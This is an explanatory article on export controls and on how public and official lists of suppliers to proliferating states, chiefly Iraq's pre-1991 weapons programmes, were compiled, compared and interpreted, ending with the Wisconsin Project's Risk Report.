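# Tracking the Suppliers of Dual-Use Technology to States of Proliferation Concern, from Iraq's Weapons Programmes to AI Chips

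## Dual-use goods, export controls and the people who track sellers

A dual-use good is an item with ordinary civilian uses that can also serve a weapons or military programme. A typical example is the flow-forming machine, a large machine tool whose rollers move along a metal blank and press it onto a rotating form to shape it. Car-parts makers use such machines for wheels and transmission components, and missile programmes use them for rocket motor cases and nozzles, according to the handbook to the control list of the Missile Technology Control Regime, MTCR (2017). *Illicit Nuclear Procurement Networks and Nuclear Proliferation*, by Boureston and Russell, notes that the machines can also make gas cylinders, pressure cookers and rotors for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. A sales manager cannot tell from an order for one machine which of these the customer intends to make.

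States that want nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or the missiles to carry them, usually have to buy from abroad. Salisbury (2014) writes in *Open Source Intelligence and Proliferation Procurement* that they lack the industry to produce everything they need in sufficient quantity and quality. For decades, researchers, journalists and inspectors have used the traces these purchases leave to identify the sellers and compile their names.

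A supplier here is a firm, person or agency that sold, brokered or shipped a sensitive item, whether or not it knew the final use. A supplier database is a structured set of records linking named suppliers to items, buyers, dates and the evidence for each link. Most of those who compile such databases outside government work from public sources, meaning anything the public can lawfully read, obtain or buy, such as court files, company registers, press reports and commercial trade data. The best-known cases concern Iraq, Iran, Pakistan and Russia. The newest concerns the sale to China of AI chips, the high-performance processors that train and run large AI models.

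### How export control works

Governments require exporters to ask permission for certain dual-use goods and certain customers. They do not try to ban the trade, because too many everyday products share their materials and underlying technology with weapons of mass destruction, as Kassenova (2012) notes in *Preventing WMD Proliferation*. The first tool for identifying which exports need permission is the control list, a catalogue of items with technical thresholds. The missile list, for example, covers a flow-forming machine only if it can take computer control and can coordinate more than two axes of movement at once.

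The wording of such entries matters. In the 1980s, West German law did not define when a machine was "specially designed" for making weapons. According to exportcontrols.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*, officials of the manufacturer H+H Metalform, which sold flow-forming machines to Iraq, argued that a theoretical civilian use was enough to make a machine merely dual-use. At the time, exporters could often ship dual-use items from Germany without a licence.

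Three informal groups of governments draw up most of the export control lists that concern weapons of mass destruction. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which grew out of meetings in London in 1975 after India's 1974 nuclear test, sets guidelines for exports of nuclear equipment and, since 1992, of dual-use items that could help a nuclear weapons programme. The Australia Group coordinates controls on chemical and biological items, and its participants require export licences for 89 chemicals that could be used to make chemical weapons. The Missile Technology Control Regime, which seven governments founded in 1987, covers the means of making missiles, rockets and drones as well as the weapons and vehicles themselves. Its tightest controls apply to those that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres.

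None of these groups issues licences. The Nuclear Suppliers Group takes no collective decisions on applications, and its guidelines become binding only when a member government writes them into national law, according to the group's own account, *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), circulated by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. In the UK government's *UK export control list* (2025), for example, a code letter beneath an entry shows which international agreement it came from. Members of the nuclear group do notify one another when they refuse a dual-use sale, and they have agreed to consult the member that refused a sale before approving it themselves. This makes it harder for a buyer to try one member country after another, but it does little about sellers elsewhere. The missile handbook names sixteen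 countries that produce flow-forming machines, and three of them (China, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates) are not among the missile regime's 35 partners.

To export a listed item, the exporter applies for a licence. In the European Union, the application must identify the destination, the end use and the end user, meaning the organisation that will finally use the item, which may not be the buyer named on the order. An individual licence covers one exporter and one end user for up to two years, while general authorisations allow exports to destinations such as Japan and Canada under standing conditions, according to *Dual-use export controls*, a summary on the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex.

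The licensing office will often want an end-user statement as well. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Part 2 Guidelines* (2023), the supplier should obtain a statement of the uses and locations of the goods and an explicit assurance that nobody will use them in nuclear explosive activity. The missile guidelines also call for a promise from the recipient's government not to pass the items on without consent. A buyer who plans diversion, the movement of a lawfully sold item to an end user or country for which it was not authorised, will still sign such promises.

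A weapons programme can get around a control list by buying goods that fall just below its thresholds. Catch-all controls address this by requiring a licence for an unlisted item when the exporter knows, or has been told, that the buyer is linked to a weapons programme. Under the MTCR guidelines, an exporter needs authorisation if the authorities have told it of a possible missile use. If the exporter is itself aware of such a use, it must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require authorisation. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted a catch-all provision in 2004, and EU rules also cover military uses in countries under an arms embargo.

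Both triggers depend on what the exporter knows, so one that has received no warning and asked no questions may never meet either. This is one practical reason to publish the names of suspect buyers, because exporters then find it harder to plead ignorance. Even so, few specialists expect controls to stop a determined state. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of the US Congress, concluded in *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994) that controls cannot completely block proliferation but do make it harder.

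### Who counts as a "state of proliferation concern"

A "state of proliferation concern" is one that other governments believe is seeking or expanding nuclear, chemical, biological or missile capabilities, and to which they restrict sensitive sales. No treaty lists these states. Each exporting government decides for itself which states qualify, although UN sanctions on a country such as North Korea give that assessment wider backing. Under the missile guidelines, a government should weigh the "capabilities and objectives" of the recipient's missile and space programmes, but the decision is left to its sovereign judgement.

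Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gives every party an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment for it. *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, 2025) describes how developing states regularly argue that supply controls infringe that right. The United States has answered that the right is not unconditional and that a supplier may first judge whether a transfer fits the treaty's aims. Suppliers do not all take the same side. China takes part in the Nuclear Suppliers Group but has also submitted three UN General Assembly resolutions on access to peaceful technology, which the Assembly adopted with growing support in 2021, 2022 and 2024.

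Critics of the Australia Group similarly argue that it conflicts with the promise of technical exchange in the Biological Weapons Convention, while its participants regard it as a complement to that treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Australia Group at a Glance*. The suppliers' best evidence is their record of refusals. According to the account that the IAEA circulated, almost all the refused applications concerned states whose nuclear programmes lie outside international inspection. This is the suppliers' description of their own conduct, but it does suggest that the controls affect a much smaller group than the developing world as a whole.

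The label also covers states in quite different legal positions. Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so its nuclear weapons did not violate it, even where its buyers broke the export laws of supplier countries. The treaty recognises Russia and China as nuclear-weapon states, and other governments restrict their purchases on other grounds. The EU removed Russia from its general export authorisations in 2022 because of the attack on Ukraine, and the United States limits sales of AI chips to China under national security rules. Each entry in a supplier database therefore needs to record which rule applied to the sale and when, because the same shipment to Russia might be routine in one year and an offence a few years later.

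### The route of one purchase

If a missile programme in a restricted country ordered a flow-forming machine directly from the manufacturer, the licensing office would probably refuse the export. The programme therefore orders it by an indirect route, and each stage may leave a record that outsiders can find.

The manufacturer sells the machine to a distributor, as it does every week. Its catalogue, its list of dealers and both firms' entries in company registers are public, but any licence file normally stays with the authorities. EU exporters must keep invoices and transport papers for five years, with the name of the consignee and, when known, the end user. Researchers would most like to see these documents, which usually become public only when a prosecutor presents them in court. The European Commission's annual report gives the number, value and destination of licences and refusals,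 which shows the overall trade but cannot be used to identify a particular seller.

Next a broker approaches the distributor. A broker arranges the deal between buyer and seller and may never touch the goods, so there may be no customs entry in its name. A court file is often the first public trace of its part in the sale. The broker presents a front company as the buyer, an innocent-looking business that hides the real end user. Front companies can be traced because they have to exist on paper. A company register may give the directors, address and founding date. A researcher can compare these with the details of firms already under restriction, such as those on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's public list of foreign parties to which specified exports need a licence.

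The machine then travels through a third country on the way to its destination, a practice called transshipment. If that country's trade data are on sale, the journey may appear as a shipment record, a customs or bill-of-lading entry that names the sender and receiver of one consignment. The entry usually includes an HS code, the customs number that classifies a traded product, but the code is usually too broad to separate controlled from uncontrolled versions of the same machine. The shipper chooses the description beside it. In 1981 US officials at Kennedy Airport seized zirconium, a metal with nuclear uses, on its way to a front company run by a retired Pakistani colonel. Boureston and Russell report that the label described the package as mountaineering equipment, and the paperwork would have preserved that false description if the shipment had passed.

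Evidence often runs out on the last stage of an item's journey. A tender notice, a staff member's scientific article or a satellite image of a new workshop may reveal the end user, or it may stay unidentified until inspectors arrive. The purchasing state can also bypass commercial channels for part of the route. Salisbury (2019) observes in *An evolving state of play* that procurement networks use diplomats, intelligence services and state-connected transport. Iraq, for example, used its commercial attaché in Bonn to find willing German firms. Public evidence is therefore usually better near the manufacturer than near the weapons plant, and many supplier lists establish that a firm sold something to a suspicious buyer but not where the item ended up.

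More developing countries now make dual-use goods, and others serve as transshipment points or financing hubs, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Illicit Trade Networks*. The number of firms a tracker has to watch depends on concentration, the degree to which a few firms account for the supply at one stage of a supply chain. A few firms may make a product that many others resell.

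### What the supplier knew

The methods Pakistan's buyers used from the 1970s onward show that suppliers to the same programme can differ in what they know and intend. The buyers hid critical components in long lists of useless materials so that suppliers would not realise what programme they were supplying. They paid inflated prices to persuade indifferent firms to overlook licence requirements. They also enlisted members of the Pakistani diaspora, and the nuclear engineer A. Q. Khan built his later network partly from old schoolmates and colleagues. Some of these people meant to help, out of conviction or friendship, though money was often a motive too.

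A list that omits this distinction can mislead even when every entry is accurate. If a gauge maker whose product passed through three resellers appears beside a firm that falsified its papers, readers will tend to judge them alike. Counting entries can also mislead, because a large manufacturer with a popular product may appear in dozens of them while the broker who organised the purchases appears in only one. The remedies also differ. A warning may be enough for an unwitting manufacturer, but a careless one may respond only to fines, and a committed broker will probably reopen under another name.

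It is hard to prove what a supplier knew, but documents sometimes provide the evidence. When the West German firm NTG exported a plant for recovering tritium, a gas used in nuclear weapons, to Pakistan in 1985, its licence papers described the plant as a heavy water purifier, which is hard to explain as an accident. Other cases are less clear because officials were involved. Scientists at the Karlsruhe Nuclear Research Center, which the West German government largely owned, transferred equipment to Pakistan and trained its scientists, and economics ministry officials let exports continue despite US intelligence reports of illegal transfers. Boureston and Russell suggest the term "grey" market for such trade, since some of the deals exploited gaps in the law without plainly breaking it. A careful database would record separately whether a supplier held a licence and what it knew.

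### Who compiles the lists, and why

Governments keep the most complete lists of suppliers, but most of these lists are private. Licensing offices use them to decide applications, and prosecutors build cases from overlapping material. Published lists such as the Entity List name buyers far more often than sellers, because their main purpose is to tell exporters whom to avoid. UN weapons inspectors and the expert panels that monitor sanctions work back from the equipment to the supplier. They can examine equipment on site or ask a government to trace a serial number, but they depend on the cooperation of member states, which may not want their own companies named in a public report.

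Non-profit organisations have no such powers and rely mainly on public sources. The Institute for Science and International Security in Washington publishes studies of smuggling cases and an index that ranks 200 countries by the quality of their trade controls. *Correlating Countries’ Commitment to Non-Proliferation with their Level of Strategic Trade Control* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2022) uses the index to compare groups of states. The Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, another American non-profit, produces the Risk Report, a database of suspect firms for exporters and licensing officers. Journalists name suppliers chiefly to inform the public and to embarrass a company or ministry into making a change. Commercial screening firms merge official lists with company and press data and sell the result to banks and exporters, who check each new customer against it.

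These purposes call for different standards of proof. A prosecutor needs evidence of knowledge that will hold up at trial, so court records are reliable but few. A bank screening payments accepts many false positives, meaning firms or shipments flagged as suspicious that turn out to be innocent, because it would rather stop ten harmless transfers than miss one bad one. A newspaper has to be sure enough to print a name and defend it against a libel claim. Errors arise when a name moves from one setting to another without its evidence. For example, a screening product may repeat a press allegation as a bare match, which an exporter then reads as a finding of guilt.

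## Iraq before 1991 and the public lists of its suppliers

Outsiders who compile a list of suppliers usually have no way to check it, but Iraq is an exception. After a US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in 1991, the UN Security Council sent in inspectors who could enter factories, ministries and banks. According to The New York Times' *Who Armed Iraq* (1993), few defeated countries have been so open to outside scrutiny. The IAEA handled the nuclear programme, and two successive UN commissions, UNSCOM until 1999 and then UNMOVIC, handled chemical and biological weapons and missiles. Journalists and researchers had begun naming the sellers before the inspectors arrived, so their lists can be compared with what the inspectors later learned.

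### Timmerman's 207 firms

Kenneth Timmerman, an investigative journalist in Paris, compiled one of the earliest and most cited lists. The Simon Wiesenthal Center, a Jewish human rights organisation in Los Angeles, published his 54-page report, *The Poison Gas Connection*, just before German reunification in October 1990. The news agency JTA reported that it named 207 companies in 22 countries that had supplied Iraq over the previous decade, and gave each firm's location and the type of goods or expertise it had sold. Nathaniel Hurd, in a message to the discussion list of the Campaign Against Sanctions on Iraq, also gives 207 companies but 21 countries, citing a 1997 book by Leonard Cole, which in turn cites page 46 of the report.

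West Germany had the most companies, with 86. The United States and Britain had 18 each, Austria 17, France 16, Italy 12 and Switzerland 11. These seven countries account for 178 of the 207 companies, and all other countries account for the remaining 29.

Timmerman took most of his data from public sources and added some intelligence reports. He covered chemical, biological, nuclear, missile and computer technology, and dealt with Libya as well as Iraq. The publication included a paper that the West German government had given to parliament in February 1989 about German firms in Libya's chemical weapons programme.

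Timmerman told the story at greater length in his 1991 book, *The Death Lobby*. Gary Milhollin, director of the Wisconsin Project, wrote in his review, *How Western greed created Hussein's Iraq*, that most of the deals had already appeared in print and that the book's achievement was to bring them together. A story about one German contractor means little until someone compares it with a story about another that sold to the same Iraqi buyer. This method missed any deal that no reporter, prosecutor or intelligence officer had noticed. In 1992 Timmerman published a similar survey of Iran, Syria and Libya, which named 300 firms in 36 countries, including 100 German firms, according to JTA's *Iran, Syria and Libya Amassing Huge Arsenals, New Report Says*.

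### The American licence records

The Wisconsin Project worked from official records. The US Commerce Department, which licensed exports of dual-use goods, kept its decisions secret and would not confirm that a given application existed. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Keeping Strong Dual-Use Controls in Place*, the group worked with Congress to press the department for its records on Iraq. On 11 March 1991, less than two weeks after the fighting stopped, Commerce released a list of the licences it had approved since 1985.

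The Wisconsin Project's *Licensing Mass Destruction* analyses that list, covering 771 approved cases worth more than $1.5 billion. For each licence, the list gave the equipment, date, value, Iraqi buyer and claimed use. The group compared the buyers with information about Iraqi weapons sites from officials, intelligence documents and the press, and identified sixteen that had built, equipped or run such sites. All sixteen had bought American computers, worth about $25 million in total. Some applicants hardly disguised their purpose. A procurement agent for Iraq's Scud missile programme obtained machine tools and lasers worth $1.4 million for military repair work that, according to the application, included rocket cases.

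The group blamed the Commerce Department for most of this. The Pentagon could object on proliferation grounds only in an interagency committee on nuclear exports, which saw 24 of the 771 cases. Commerce also kept licensing computers for the organisation behind Sa'ad 16, Iraq's main missile research site, after the Pentagon warned it about the site in November 1986.

The $1.5 billion is the value of the exports Commerce permitted, not of what exporters delivered. According to the same analysis, Iraq bought $96 million worth of American computers, a quarter of all its dual-use imports from the United States, which would put the total for those imports below $400 million.

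Commerce had left the exporters' names out of the records it released, so the Wisconsin Project had to identify them from other sources where it could. The records also omitted some known sales. Electronic Associates, a New Jersey firm, had sold Sa'ad 16 a computer designed for wind-tunnel experiments on missiles. It shipped the computer in January 1987, eight months before the National Security Council decided to block the sale, but the released records do not show the licence.

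The list also left out goods that officials had decided needed no licence. In 1989 another New Jersey firm, Consarc, told the department that a furnace it wanted to sell could aid a nuclear programme, and officials replied that it could go ahead without a licence. The White House stopped the shipment in 1990 after someone outside the government alerted the Pentagon. Officials had also edited the records before release. They deleted a note that one customer, a radar factory, was "involved in military matters".

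### What the inspectors found

In *Iraq's procurement for its weapons of mass destruction programmes* (2005), an annex to a report to the Security Council, UNMOVIC found that more than 200 foreign suppliers had provided major items that Iraq used directly in its chemical, biological and missile programmes between the mid-1970s and 1990. The suppliers included government agencies, private companies and individual brokers. About 80 branches of foreign banks handled the payments, and dozens of transshipment companies helped to move the goods.

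The chemical programme depended most on imports. Iraq bought about 95 per cent of its precursor chemicals, the ingredients of chemical warfare agents, from abroad. Foreign contractors designed most of the production plants, although not as dedicated weapons plants. Only some suppliers knew what their goods were for. *Iraq's Procurement Activities*, a chapter of UNMOVIC's 2007 compendium, repeats these figures but says there were "many" cases of suppliers who did not know, whereas the earlier text says only that there were cases.

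The commission describes eight kinds of evidence. The last column of the table is a judgement of what an outside researcher could have obtained, based on what journalists and non-profit groups did obtain.

| Evidence | What the inspectors learned from it | Could an outsider have had it? |
|---|---|---|
| Records from the governments of supplier countries | What firms had sold to Iraq. This was the main source at the start, though cooperation varied | Rarely. The US licence list of 1991 is an exception |
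| Direct contact with former suppliers | What Iraq had ordered, how much, and with what adaptations | Partly. Anyone can ask, but firms have little reason to answer |
| Data that individual governments had gathered on Iraqi purchasing | Contacts between Iraqi agencies, middlemen and suppliers | Only through leaks, such as the intelligence reports Timmerman used |
| Iraq's own declarations | Purchases and, in many cases, suppliers new to the inspectors | Only years later, through a leak and a lawsuit |
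| Labels, serial numbers and packaging on site | Makers and sellers, and often a code for the end user | No |
| Searches of documents in Iraqi ministries and companies | Tenders, contracts and shipping papers | No |
| Inspections of bank branches in Iraq | Which organisation had paid for what | No, although some foreign bank records came out |
| Interviews with Iraqi staff, from managers to truck drivers | How each stage of a purchase worked | Hardly, while Saddam Hussein was in power |

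An outsider could have obtained some of the evidence held by sellers and their governments, but almost none of the evidence in Iraq. The inspectors had the advantage of being able to combine the two. In one case they identified a former supplier from the original packaging of materials they found in Iraq. The supplier told them which types of bacterial growth medium it had sold to Iraq, and how much. The inspectors used this information to press Iraq to admit parts of its offensive biological weapons programme, which it did in 1995. They also used serial numbers from another supplier to help account for Iraq's imported missiles, and suppliers' data to find dozens of pieces of chemical equipment that Iraq had not declared.

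### Two totals that do not confirm each other

UNMOVIC's total of "more than 200" suppliers and Timmerman's 207 cover different things, so their similarity doesn't prove Timmerman right. UNMOVIC had no mandate for nuclear weapons, so its total leaves out suppliers that sold only to the nuclear programme, while Timmerman included them. There were quite a few of these. In a January 1993 *Washington Times* report, reproduced on acamedia.info, Maurizio Zifferero of the IAEA described a list of 80 apparent nuclear suppliers, half named by Iraq and half found through inspections.

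The periods differ too, since Timmerman looked at one decade and UNMOVIC went back to the mid-1970s. UNMOVIC counted agencies and individual brokers as well as companies, but only those that provided major items for direct use in the weapons programmes. Timmerman's report also covered Libya, although JTA describes the 207 as suppliers of Iraq.

Even if the scopes had matched, two lists with similar totals could differ greatly. Two lists of 200 firms might share 180 names or only 20. The comparison has to be made name by name, but UNMOVIC deliberately withheld the names of companies, individuals and supplier countries.

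UNMOVIC explains that governments gave it their most sensitive information only once they were satisfied that it could keep a secret. Milhollin, however, wrote in 1991 that Germany and France were lobbying to keep the UN's supplier list secret to protect their companies, while the United States reportedly favoured publication. Both accounts may be true. The promise of secrecy brought the inspectors information they would not otherwise have had, but it also spared governments embarrassment and left the public with a total that no outsider could check.

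### The leaked declaration and the suppliers nobody listed

Some of the suppliers' names became public anyway. In December 2002 Iraq gave the UN a declaration of about 12,000 pages on its weapons programmes, including the foreign firms that had supplied them. The United States took the UN's copy and duplicated it for the other permanent members of the Security Council. The ten rotating members were to receive an edited version, and Dawn reported at the time that it was unclear whether this would include the suppliers. Andreas Zumach, a correspondent for the Berlin newspaper *die tageszeitung* who had obtained unedited parts of the text, said the edited version left them out. He published the names of 24 American firms, which Democracy Now! repeated.

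An article from the *Independent*, reprinted in ZNetwork's *U.S. Corps in Iraq* (2002), puts the total at 150 foreign companies, about 80 of them German. A press report on the leak, in the Global Policy Forum's archive, noted that it was unclear which companies had sold what, whether they had known the purpose, and which sales had broken the law.

Too little has been published to show how far this list overlaps with Timmerman's, though Hewlett-Packard appears on both. Timmerman counted 18 American firms and Zumach 24, so at least six of Zumach's were missing from Timmerman's American total. Timmerman did not necessarily overlook them. The leaked list has an American entry for Carl Zeiss, for instance, which Timmerman could have placed under Germany. The leak is also not an independent check on UNMOVIC's 2007 chapter, which drew on the same declaration.

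If two lists could be matched properly, the overlap would give a rough estimate of how many suppliers both had missed. Biologists use the same method to count the fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then catch some more and see what share carries a mark. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one list has 207 suppliers and another has 200, and that 120 names appear on both. The second list has then caught 120 of the first list's 207 names, or 58 per cent. If it is equally good at catching all other suppliers, its 200 names are also about 58 per cent of the whole, and the total is:

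207 × 200 / 120 = 345

The two lists together contain 287 different names (207 + 200 − 120), so about 58 suppliers would be on neither.

This works only if the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list does not make a firm more likely to be on the other. Lists that share sources are not independent. If the true total were about 517, two independent lists of these lengths would have about 80 names in common. If both compilers also relied on the same newspaper series, and it put another 40 names on both lists without changing their lengths, the overlap would rise to 120 and the formula would again give 345. The estimate would then miss a third of the suppliers, and both lists would look more complete than they are.

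Differences in scope can instead make the estimate too high. If 37 of the 207 firms sold only nuclear goods, a list that excludes nuclear suppliers could not have included them. The compiler should remove them first, which lowers the estimate to 170 × 200 / 120, or about 283. A large manufacturer is also likely to appear on every list, while a one-man brokerage may appear on none, so the overlap will be too large and the estimated total too small even if the compilers never share a source.

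The formula can mislead when one list draws on another. In 2003 the newspaper LA Weekly published a list of about 90 American companies and US affiliates that had done business with Iraq. It includes 21 of Zumach's 24 American firms. The formula would therefore put the total at about 104 American suppliers, with only ten or so still unknown. But the newspaper named interviews with Zumach among its sources, along with Timmerman's book, the Wisconsin Project's databases and reports by UN inspectors, so much of the overlap may come from copying. UNMOVIC's inspectors also used open sources and intelligence reports in some of their work, so their findings were not fully independent of public ones.

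### What the counts measure

LA Weekly also counted foreign suppliers, but it ranked the countries differently from Timmerman. It listed 24 British firms and 18 German ones, while he listed 18 British and 86 German. The newspaper worked largely from American material, including Senate hearings, Commerce Department records and the files of an Italian bank that had financed exports to Iraq. A German firm was likely to appear in this material only if its business had involved the United States. Timmerman found 18 American firms before the Commerce Department released its licence list, and LA Weekly found about 90 afterwards, although it also included ordinary commercial and military sales that he might have left out.

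Supplier lists therefore tend to be longest for the countries with the most open records. Germany's count of 86 firms partly reflects how much Germans had published about their own companies. The government had reported to parliament on the Libyan case, and in January 1989 the magazine *Stern* had printed a list of the laboratories at Sa'ad 16. A short entry for a country with a closed bureaucracy and a controlled press may mean that it sold little, or only that nobody could find out. However, Iraq knew whom it had paid without relying on the German press, and more than half the companies in its own declaration were German.

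For *The Means to Make the Poisons Came From the West*, Milhollin (2003) and two colleagues analysed the chemical-weapons imports that Iraq itself had declared to inspectors in the late 1990s and confirmed in 2002. German and French firms had sold by far the most specialised chemical equipment, which Milhollin considered the most important category because the other imports would have been of little use without it.

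Milhollin assigned each item to the exporter's country rather than the manufacturer's, because the exporter had decided to sell a sensitive item to Iraq. LA Weekly reports an allegation that Alcolac, a chemical company in Baltimore, sold more than 300 tons of a mustard gas precursor through a trader called Nu Kraft Mercantile Corporation. Under Milhollin's rule, only the trader might appear on the list, though a count by manufacturer would include Alcolac. The rule suits an inquiry into who was responsible, but a government deciding where to intervene would also need to know the manufacturer, since the next trader may buy from the same company.

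Milhollin trusted Iraq's admissions because Iraq generally admitted a purchase only after learning that the inspectors already knew about it, so the purchases it admitted had probably taken place. He was less confident in the quantities it reported for chemicals and munitions, because Iraq sometimes lied about these to protect suppliers or hide stocks. He thought the figures for equipment, which came in countable units, were reliable.

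UNMOVIC's experience was slightly different. Iraq did not know exactly what suppliers had told the inspectors, and in many cases it volunteered names that were new to them. Either way, the admitted sales are likely to be real. But if Iraq had confirmed only what inspectors already knew, its declarations would not have helped to find the suppliers that everyone had missed.

The number of firms also gives little indication of how much each one contributed. UNMOVIC describes three companies that together supplied the shells and rockets, or assemblies for them, for nearly 140,000 chemical munitions. One had also carried out test firings for Iraq using harmless liquids. The total counts these three the same as three firms that each sold one laboratory instrument.

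The ranking of supplier countries changes again when it is based on the value of sales. Milhollin and his colleague Kelly Motz, in *A Vile Business* (The Wall Street Journal, 2003), reported an earlier study in which Germany accounted for half of all sales by value, Switzerland for about 8 per cent, and Italy and France for 4 per cent each. France is fifth in Timmerman's count of firms, joint third by value, and close to the top for chemical equipment.

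Michael Krepon, president of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, raised a larger objection in *The Gunrunners of the Gulf*, his review of *The Death Lobby*. He argued that Timmerman was wrong to conclude from a survey of mainly Western companies that the West had armed Iraq. The Soviet Union was by far Iraq's biggest supplier of combat aircraft and tanks. The Congressional Research Service had calculated that the Soviet Union sold Iraq three times more weaponry from 1983 to 1990 than all other European states combined.

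This is a fair criticism of the book's subtitle, *How the West Armed Iraq*, but it does not invalidate Timmerman's list, which concerns technology rather than finished weapons. Krepon himself explained that Moscow had been much more restrained with the building blocks of unconventional weapons, so Iraq had to look for those mainly in Europe. MERIP's *Iraq's Military Power* (1991) similarly distinguishes Iraq's purchases of finished weapons, including more than $25 billion in major systems in the 1980s, from its efforts, beginning in about 1984, to build an arms industry with foreign technology.

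The line is harder to draw for missiles, however. Milhollin and Motz note that the Soviet Union sold Iraq 819 Scud-type missiles, and that a German firm later supplied 35 turbopumps to improve their engines. An account of who made it possible for Iraq to strike Tel Aviv must include both sales, but a list of dual-use suppliers would include only the German one.

### How Iraq changed its suppliers and routes

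Iraq's suppliers and buying methods changed over time. Until the mid-1980s no international controls covered dual-use chemical and biological goods or missile technology, and purchasing was simple. An Iraqi agency opened an account, approached a foreign firm directly and signed a contract, and the supplier normally arranged the shipping. In 1984 a UN mission found that chemical weapons had been used in the Iran-Iraq War, and several governments responded by requiring licences to export certain precursors. The Australia Group began to coordinate these controls in 1985, and the Missile Technology Control Regime soon added its own.

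Iraq admitted that these measures hampered its weapons programmes. The chemical programme ran short of precursors and equipment. The biological programme tried and failed to buy fermenters for a dedicated production plant. The measures also hampered a project to develop a two-stage missile with a foreign partner.

But the controls did not stop the trade. Iraq moved much of its buying to companies and subsidiaries in countries that had no such rules yet, and tried to stockpile whatever might become hard to get. It also used civilian bodies as fronts. The state oil refining organisation signed contracts for the chemical programme, and the ministries of agriculture and health obtained laboratory equipment for the biological one.

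Brokers obtained end-user certificates in third countries. The goods were then transshipped several times before reaching one of Iraq's neighbours, where an Iraqi shipping company collected them. Iraqi officials abroad, mostly from the intelligence service, sometimes paid brokers in cash to avoid leaving a paper trail. According to exportcontrols.info, the nuclear programme's procurement office also split up the shopping list for each project and mixed in items from other projects, so that foreign intelligence agencies would not recognise what Iraq was building.

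Iraq also acquired suppliers, and during the 1980s it built a network of companies under its control in Europe, Japan and the United States. According to exportcontrols.info, this network is well documented because of Iraq's declarations, British official inquiries and German court cases. One of the companies was Matrix Churchill, a British maker of machine tools in which Iraqis held a controlling interest. A list that recorded it only as a British supplier would not have shown that the buyer and the seller were, in effect, the same party.

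The indirect route was expensive, because every stage needed its own bank accounts and fees. UNMOVIC found that Iraq had obtained more than 1,000 tons of precursors this way, including several hundred tons of one key chemical with a false end-user certificate. By 1994 Iraq had declared imports of 17,657 tons of traceable precursors, according to CBW Events. If the two figures are comparable, most of the material probably came through simpler deals, which are also the most likely to appear in a list based on public sources.

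Some of Iraq's equipment would not have looked suspicious on any list. When the biological programme could not import the equipment it needed, it took some from Iraqi facilities that had bought it for legitimate purposes. The programme also used a plant that a foreign contractor had built to make foot-and-mouth vaccine. The original sellers may have had a genuine civilian customer, so even a careful check at the time of sale might have found nothing wrong.

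After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the Security Council banned almost all trade with it, but Iraq kept buying from abroad. From 1993 to 1995, a foreigner under contract to Iraqi missile establishments visited three countries looking for guidance system parts. In one of them he found suppliers, set up an office, opened bank accounts and shipped parts through a chain of companies. Authorities in a transit country intercepted one shipment, and Iraq then handed over the parts from earlier deliveries.

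In 1996 the Security Council introduced a system to make such purchases easier to detect. The Council had decided to let Iraq sell oil to pay for humanitarian goods and expected more trade to follow. Resolution 1051 required both Iraq and the supplier's government to notify the UN before any dual-use item on an agreed list was shipped. The system did not license sales, but it gave the inspectors two reports of the same sale, which they could compare with each other and with Iraq's half-yearly declarations. They could then examine the goods at the border, in storage and at the end user's premises.

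Between 1996 and 1998 the inspectors found no sign that Iraq had tried to use declared imports for banned weapons. They did find listed goods that nobody had reported. Iraq said it had bought these on the "local market", meaning from private Iraqi traders with their own foreign contacts. The notification system could not detect a sale that neither side reported, so inspectors had to find such goods on site. After the inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, supplier governments continued to send notifications, but Iraq prepared its own and did not send them, and inspectors could no longer visit the sites. During this period Iraq imported at least 380 engines for a missile that UNMOVIC later ruled illegal.

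The Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that investigated Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion, examined the same years using captured documents and interviews with former officials. Its *Procurement Suppliers in the Transition and Miscalculation Phases, 1998 to 2003* identifies eight new procurement partners. Companies in Russia, North Korea, Poland, India, Belarus, Taiwan and Egypt sold military or dual-use goods, and Yemen served as a transshipment point. The group attributed the growth to high profits, poor export controls, weak government supervision and a lack of international condemnation.

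These partners were new only compared with the earlier years of sanctions, since Soviet and Egyptian suppliers had sold arms to Iraq before 1991. Some older sources also remained. The Iraq Survey Group's *Supplying Iraq With Prohibited Commodities* lists French and Italian companies among those that seem to have engaged in trade with possible uses in weapons of mass destruction. But West Germany, Britain, Austria and Switzerland, which together accounted for nearly two-thirds of Timmerman's firms, are in neither group.

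The individual cases also look different from those of the 1980s. An Indian company called NEC designed and built a plant for ammonium perchlorate, the main ingredient of modern solid rocket fuel, and continued to sell to Iraq after the Indian government began an investigation in 2001. North Korean firms had signed contracts worth $10 million by mid-2001, although the Survey Group found no evidence that they had delivered long-range missiles. A doctoral student with links to Iraqi intelligence helped to found Ewex, a front company in Poland that used scrap dealers to collect engines from decommissioned anti-aircraft missiles. Someone still watching the German manufacturers of 1990 would have had no reason to check these dealers. The Survey Group estimates that Iraq obtained about 280 engines from Poland, many of them damaged. One contract priced them at roughly $13,000 each.

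## How the Risk Report and Iran Watch build a supplier profile

The lists of Iraq's suppliers described past sales, but an exporter with a new order needs a current list of the buyers and middlemen to avoid. The Wisconsin Project, which had analysed the American licence records on Iraq, began maintaining such a list in 1995 with the Risk Report. In 2004 it launched Iran Watch, a public website that covers Iran's weapons programmes and profiles their suppliers.

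### Why the Risk Report began

During the 1990s the United States and other supplier countries introduced catch-all controls, which required exporters to consider the customer as well as the item. Governments did not give exporters a list of dangerous customers, according to *Risk Report*, the Wisconsin Project's web page about its database of the same name. The Project started the database to provide such a list.

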